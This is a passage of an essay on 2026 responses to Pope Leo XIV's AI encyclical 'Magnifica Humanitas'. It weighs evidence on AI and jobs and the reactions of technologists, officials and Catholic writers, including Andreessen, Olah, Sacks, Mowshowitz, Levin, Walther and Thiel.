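### If AI could do every job

Andreessen writes that if machines replaced all existing labour, prices would fall almost to zero, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire as many people and AI systems as they could. If AI took those jobs too, he argues, the cycle would repeat.

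His argument is weakest on wages, which he expects to rise because tools make workers more productive. If AI can do the whole job, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than the AI costs. A defender could appeal to comparative advantage and argue that, as long as AI capacity is scarce, it makes sense to use it where its lead over people is greatest and leave other work to them. This would keep people employed, but it would not guarantee them enough to live on, which Leo XIII argued in Rerum Novarum that wages should provide.

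*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, shows how growth and job losses could occur together. In its extreme scenario for 2030, the American economy grows by 15 percent a year while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Their total income could still rise, since the economy would only have to grow by a third to offset the smaller share, but the income would not be split equally between those with and without jobs. The scenario is not a forecast, and in the paper's modest scenario AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point.

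Andreessen now expects less from AI. He co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on jobs and productivity, and on 16 November 2026 he told a hearing in San Francisco that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). He said health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change", which would limit both job losses and productivity gains. He had criticised the same three sectors in 2023, but focused then on the boom that would follow if governments let AI spread. At the same hearing, the head of a large health system described faster change, saying that AI note-taking saves some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

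His new position also weakens the idea that AI's path is inevitable. If the law can hold AI back in health care, people can influence how it develops, as Leo claimed in December 2025. Andreessen thinks they are using this power badly and may cause stagnation.

### The evidence on jobs in 2026

Researchers have not found a large effect of AI on total employment. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis of 14 October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined new American graduates, whom many people expected to suffer first. It compared their unemployment in the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and with that of older graduates and young people without degrees. It found no significant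 rise, even when counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

Studies of the work most exposed to AI are less reassuring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest American payroll company up to September 2025. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces tasks rather than just helping with them.

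In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) used 34.8 million job advertisements to study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent, growth in advertisements over six months was 4.73 percent lower at firms one standard deviation more exposed to agents. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. But Tsyvinski inferred exposure indirectly, from how firms' share prices moved with the use of agents, and job advertisements do not directly measure employment.

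These results can be reconciled. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment. Some young people may also be finding work in occupations less exposed to AI, much as George would predict, though perhaps not the work they trained for.

Andreessen instead attributes job cuts to companies being badly overstaffed, and calls AI their "silver bullet excuse" (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*). This may be true of many layoffs, but it fits the payroll study less well. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm and still found the decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

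### Which of Leo's claims this evidence can test

Economists can test Leo's fear of widespread unemployment, and so far they have found little sign of it outside entry-level work. They could also test his warning that the gains will go to a few, by tracking wages, profits and workers' share of income over several years. No number of years with high employment could prove Andreessen's claim that technology will never destroy jobs, but one long period of mass unemployment caused by AI would refute it.

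Leo's view that work is for more than income can partly be tested by comparing how health and friendships change among people who lose their jobs but keep their incomes and among people who keep working. Employment figures don't measure these changes. No figures can show that a person has dignity, that someone should answer for a machine's decision, or that it is unjust for a few people to choose the machine's values. Leo could consistently hold all of these views even if AI created millions of jobs.

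The figures also don't measure the quality of the new jobs. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's 2023 essay, found its section on employment partly convincing, but asked what would follow if the new jobs were less satisfying and meaningful than the old ones. A former junior programmer who now delivers parcels counts as employed, and on Andreessen's argument the economy has worked as it should. Leo would want to know whether the new job uses the programmer's skills.

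## Replies to the encyclical from technologists, officials and Catholics in 2026

Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas* at the Vatican on 25 May 2026. He was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, according to a New Yorker article by Jill Lepore excerpted in Really Duck Soup's *What the Pope Said About A.I* (2026). The speakers included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who leads a team studying the internal workings of AI models.

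### Olah's speech and the criticism of his presence

Aleteia (2026) reports that Olah spoke for about seven minutes to a room full of cardinals and monsignors. He began with the industry's incentives, according to the text his company published, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026). He said every leading lab, including Anthropic, faces pressure to stay in business and at the front of research, as well as geopolitical pressure and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". Because good intentions don't remove these pressures, he wanted critics who are not subject to them and will tell the labs when they are failing. Andreessen's manifesto had treated such critics as part of a campaign against technology.

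The concession put little burden on Anthropic, since Olah promised no change in its conduct and gave the critics no power over it. But it is awkward for anyone who thinks AI companies can regulate themselves, and it is in slight tension with Leo's post of November 2025, which relied on the builders' own moral discernment. If Olah is right, people inside a company can't be the only judges of its work, which supports Leo's demand in the encyclical for independent oversight.

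Olah then asked for the Church's help with three questions. The first was what the world will owe the poor if AI displaces labour on a very large scale. He said no mechanism exists for sharing the gains beyond the few wealthy countries that develop AI. He also asked what a flourishing life would look like once AI is everywhere, and what the models themselves are.

Olah said people of many traditions shared the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". Leo had complained in December about the idea that AI's path is inevitable. Olah's wording leaves out that companies such as his are developing the technology.

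*Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) reports that some people took Olah's invitation as a sign of papal approval. Anthropic was then suing the Trump administration, which had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused the military unrestricted use. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared the invitation to a papal audience with a head of state, which implies no endorsement. The comparison is imperfect because Olah helped launch the encyclical, which visiting heads of state don't usually do. Lepore also mentions that Anthropic had consulted at least two delegates to the Vatican about the constitution it wrote for its model, Claude.

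### Government control as the greater danger

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI czar, co-chairs the presidential council to which Andreessen belongs. He agreed with Leo that AI must not become a tool of domination. But he asked on X what would stop governments with "sweeping power over AI development in the name of safety" from using it to "censor, surveil, and control citizens". He called this "the real alignment problem" (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

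Sacks has the same worry about governments that Leo has about companies in paragraph 107. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked whether unelected private companies didn't already have the power Sacks feared. He added that companies were facing sanctions for refusing to commit their systems to government surveillance. That example supports Sacks at least as much as Marcus, because in it a government uses its power over AI in the way Sacks fears.

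Leo has a partial answer in his principle of subsidiarity, which limits what governments should take over. He writes that "neither the individual nor the family should be subsumed by the State", a line quoted in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think*. But he doesn't explain how to keep oversight independent of a government that wants to abuse it. A law that makes companies publish their safety tests gives officials far less to misuse than a power to decide which models companies may release. Leo doesn't choose between the two, and Sacks could accept the first while opposing the second.

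### Jobs, markets and Leo XIII's record

The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said on the All-In podcast that Leo XIII "got the whole thing precisely wrong" in *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 encyclical. In remarks quoted in Rude Vulture's *Venture Capitalists Are Unhappy With The Pope's Anti AI Crusade*, Gurley said that since then the working week had fallen from over 60 hours to 34, real wages had risen eight- to tenfold, child labour in the United States had fallen from 18 percent to zero, and global poverty had fallen from 75 percent to under 10 percent.

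Gurley's list is odd evidence for this, since Leo XIII had asked for several of the changes on it. The list would support Gurley's argument if growth alone had caused these changes. Growth surely explains much of the rise in wages, but laws and unions helped shorten hours and end child labour.

Blake Scholl, who runs a company developing a supersonic airliner, called the encyclical a "bad take" and warned against clinging to jobs. Leo wants companies to create and protect employment before the losses come, though he does not ask them to preserve every existing job. In *RTMH*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that this would do far more damage than letting the economy change and redistributing the proceeds. He blames similar labour protections for Europe's weak growth. He also disputes Leo's claim that the gap between nations is widening, since global inequality has been falling for some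 time.

Mowshowitz calls Leo XIV's outlook socialist. One of his readers objected that Leo XIII had rejected socialism, and that West Germany's post-war market economy drew on the same Catholic teaching. West Germany grew quickly, so the teaching is evidently compatible with prosperity, though that doesn't justify every labour law passed in its name. Mowshowitz is arguing about wealth, so he doesn't really address Leo XIV's point that a payment can't replace the chance to contribute.

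Mowshowitz is more persuasive on algorithms. Leo fears that when software decides who deserves something, compassion disappears and nobody notices the injustice. Mowshowitz replies that poor people often do better under strict rules, because they lack the connections that sway human judges. His example is the SAT, an American university admissions test that many institutions dropped in the name of equality. He says poor students win more places with the test than when admissions officers judge each applicant as a whole.

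Leo could accept this and still insist that somebody answer for the rule and that rejected applicants be able to challenge it. Mowshowitz thinks even that demand is impossible to meet and so amounts to a ban, because nobody can fully explain an AI system's decision or a human's. But courts and employers hold people responsible without being able to read their minds. They ask for reasons and check them against the evidence, and a bank could do something similar with its lending software.

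### Machine intelligence and human meaning

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had welcomed TBPN's criticism of the word "decel" in November, was disappointed by the encyclical. He wrote that people are building machines smarter than themselves at the things they care about most, and that this is "a kind of grand humbling for humanity". Letters from Leo's *'The Grand Humbling'* quotes his view that the pope avoids this subject by saying that AI can't "really" do one thing or another. Ball wanted the Church to consider what people should do once they are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet, not to attribute souls to machines.

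The dispute centres on paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and "do not understand what they produce". Ball thought Olah had flatly contradicted this at the presentation. Olah said there that his team finds internal states in models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he didn't know what this meant.

A state that functionally mirrors fear has some of the effects that fear has in a person, perhaps making the system more cautious. It may or may not involve any feeling, so Leo could accept all of Olah's findings and still deny that machines feel. His confidence is harder to defend, because in the paragraph before he admits that everyone, including the designers, has "only a limited understanding of their actual functioning".

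In *Idols of the Valley*, published in The New Atlantis, Yuval Levin of the American Enterprise Institute criticizes Leo for saying only what AI is not, and for moving on without arguing for it. Levin, who is Jewish and sympathetic to Catholic social doctrine, still finds Leo's answers intuitively right. He sees AI as a breakthrough in language. People can now direct computers in ordinary speech, and models match questions with good answers, apparently without the thinking that people do in between. This raises the uncomfortable question of how much human thinking is also pattern matching. Levin believes biblical religion can answer the question, but only by taking it seriously.

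Levin also wanted more about idolatry. Leo names profit as an idol, and Levin found it "frankly staggering" that Leo saw no others. He cited Psalm 115, which warns that people who make idols will become like them. An idol offers the rewards of a good life without the work that forms a person. For instance, a student who gets AI to write an essay has the essay but not the ability that writing it would have developed.

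Levin partly excuses Leo XIV because Leo XIII wrote when industrial capitalism was decades old and its effects were plain, while Leo XIV is writing near the start of a similar change. But waiting can also do harm. By 1891 many people had already spent their whole working lives in the conditions that Leo XIII condemned.

The encyclical answers part of Ball's question. If a person's worth never depended on intelligence, a more intelligent machine can't reduce it. This is less helpful to a mathematician or translator who wants to know what to do when a machine does the work better. Leo points to care, family and friendship, and warns that people who talk to machines may "gradually lose the very desire to form genuine human connections". Hale, who writes Letters from Leo, claims that most of the encyclical's 42,000 words deal with Ball's questions. That is an exaggeration, since the first two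 chapters mostly cover the history and principles of Catholic social doctrine and much of the fifth is about war.

Mowshowitz thinks paragraph 99 also explains why Leo ignores existential risk, the possibility that AI far more capable than people could destroy or permanently disempower them. Even if he's right, the paragraph doesn't justify the omission, because a system could be extremely dangerous without feeling or understanding anything. Leo could have discussed the risk without changing the paragraph.

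### Whether AI is a subject for a pope

Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, told Fox Business on 26 May that he hadn't known "tech editorializing was part of the role of being Pope". He also defended AI data centres as "positive for humanity".

That defence is itself a moral judgement, so Burgum can hardly mean that the subject is purely technical. Leo had prepared an answer, writing that the Church "cannot consider herself a stranger to the forces shaping society", in a passage that Fauria (2026) quotes in *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel*. He accepts that the Church no longer tells the state what to do and that science has its own authority.

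Burgum's complaint is stronger when limited to factual questions. A pope's office gives him no special knowledge of trends in inequality or of how much water data centres use, so Leo needs evidence on such matters like anyone else. Levin thought the encyclical's digression on the faults of GDP as an economic measure was unnecessary.

On the same day, Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, took almost the opposite view from Burgum. He told NBC News that the encyclical was "very profound" and the sort of thing people should hope for from a Church leader. Leo calls just war theory, the Church's traditional conditions for the use of force, "outdated" because he considers dialogue and diplomacy better ways to resolve conflicts. Vance, however, said that new technologies mean "you have to update 'just war' doctrine", which would keep the doctrine in use.

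Hale claims that Leo devotes a section to accelerationist rhetoric and that this section fairly describes a speech Vance gave in Paris in February 2025. Mowshowitz's paragraph-by-paragraph summary of the encyclical includes no such section. The closest passages are paragraphs 106 and 107, where Leo defends slowing down, and paragraph 110, where he calls for abandoning the race for better algorithms. They apply to Vance's speech only by inference.

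Raymond Arroyo, a Catholic broadcaster, had a different idea of the pope's job and complained that Leo rarely mentions sin. Hale dismissed this as a culture-war reflex, but Levin, who has no stake in Catholic quarrels, made a similar objection about idolatry. Leo was writing for "all men and women of goodwill", including many who don't believe in sin, and some religious readers evidently missed the religious argument.

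### Resisting AI instead of managing it

Matthew Walther, who edits the Catholic magazine The Lamp, considers AI "unambiguously evil" and Leo's interest in using it ethically beside the point. The Week's *AI* reports that he takes the lesson of Babel to be "Don't build it!" rather than to consult more people about the tower. New Savanna's *Eh?* (2026) includes longer extracts from his New York Times essay, in which he asks readers to imagine Leo XIII inviting John D. Rockefeller to hear him speak on the dignity of labour. He also says the encyclical ignores how AI helps to replace medicine as a humane profession with an algorithmic idea of health care.

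Leo rejects Walther's starting point. He writes that the main choice is not "between a 'yes' or 'no' to technology" but between two ways of building, and he defends an "authentic realism" that works out what people can achieve. If AI can help doctors find cancers earlier, a general refusal would also harm people. Walther would have to show that the harm from AI outweighs such benefits, or that the two can't be separated. Walther's example of medicine is an attempt to show that they can't, but a hospital can use AI to read scans and still employ doctors who know their patients.

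His proposal is also milder than his diagnosis. He doubts that encyclicals will make the Church a guardian of humane values, and expects resistance to come from a Christian cultural movement centred on the Mass. That might protect habits of attention and craftsmanship among those who join, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building the tower. Not all conservative Catholics share his view of the encyclical. *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, a First Things review by a man who describes himself as comfortably situated in Silicon Valley, calls the encyclical's account of the Church's social teaching "chastening".

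### Thiel and the race with China

The investor Peter Thiel attacked the encyclical on 30 June, on a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado. The panel was not recorded, so his words come from journalists' accounts. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *JD Vance's puppet master having a very normal one* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's account, in which Thiel accuses Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". According to the National Catholic Reporter, he reasoned that American policymakers might listen to Leo while China's leaders would not, so the encyclical would slow only the United States. His remarks drew laughter from the audience.

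The label is absurd, but the worry about one-sided restraint is reasonable. Leo's answer is an international agreement to curb the technological arms race, and Thiel can reply that China might refuse or cheat. But Thiel's argument applies only to measures that slow development, and a rule about who is responsible when software refuses someone a loan would hardly help China.

The Catholic scholars who answered Thiel in the National Catholic Reporter mostly discussed his motives. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian, saw a wartime mentality in which anyone "not working with us is working for the enemy". David Gibson of Fordham University thought Thiel resented all limits on what he wants, and added that China was ahead in AI. That is doubtful, since the leading models are American, and it would strengthen Thiel's case if true.

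Two weeks later, Thiel published an essay in First Things called "The Pope and the Antichrist", which hinted that Leo's predecessor Francis was an Antichrist figure. Thiel fears that the Antichrist will come as a world government or as people who halt technological progress. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes Thiel's Antichrist as "a tech and climate regulator". Leo therefore cannot satisfy him. If America alone shows restraint, China wins the race, but a global agreement strong enough to restrain both countries would look to Thiel like a step towards world government.

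### Praise, silence and Andreessen

Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, shared the full text of the encyclical and replied to an excerpt with just "yes". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, applauded Leo for speaking up. Paolo Carozza, a law professor who chairs the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, expected it to be "a defining document for our era". A comedian's video of her and a friend studying the encyclical over margaritas drew more than 3 million views on Instagram, according to Fauria, though that doesn't mean viewers agreed with Leo or read the encyclical.

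Most heads of the big AI companies said nothing about the encyclical. Hale lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk among the silent, and thinks they were waiting for the pope to go away. That may be true, but a chief executive also has little to gain from arguing with a pope or endorsing his call for regulation, and the encyclical came out on an American holiday weekend. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that day that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity. Hale treats this as an accidental reply, but Altman was not discussing Leo, so the remark is evidence only of how he sees his business.

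Andreessen does not appear in either Hale's or Mowshowitz's survey of reactions that week. Lepore's article recalled his meme but mentioned no new comment from him. These writers may have missed a reply, but any reply attracted much less attention than his November post.

### Leo's later remarks

In August, Leo warned of "economic colonialism". He had already written in the encyclical about a colonialism that takes people's data. The August warning is similar to Olah's worry that a few wealthy countries will keep the gains from AI. In October, Leo again addressed the builders of AI directly, offering AI scientists five considerations.

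On a flight from France on 28 September, Leo said that people should not panic about AI but should take experts' fears seriously. This slightly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint about dangers the encyclical omits. It also fits poorly with another of Thiel's accusations, reported on Fortune's *Peter Thiel* page, that Leo and Barack Obama are exploiting fears of AI.
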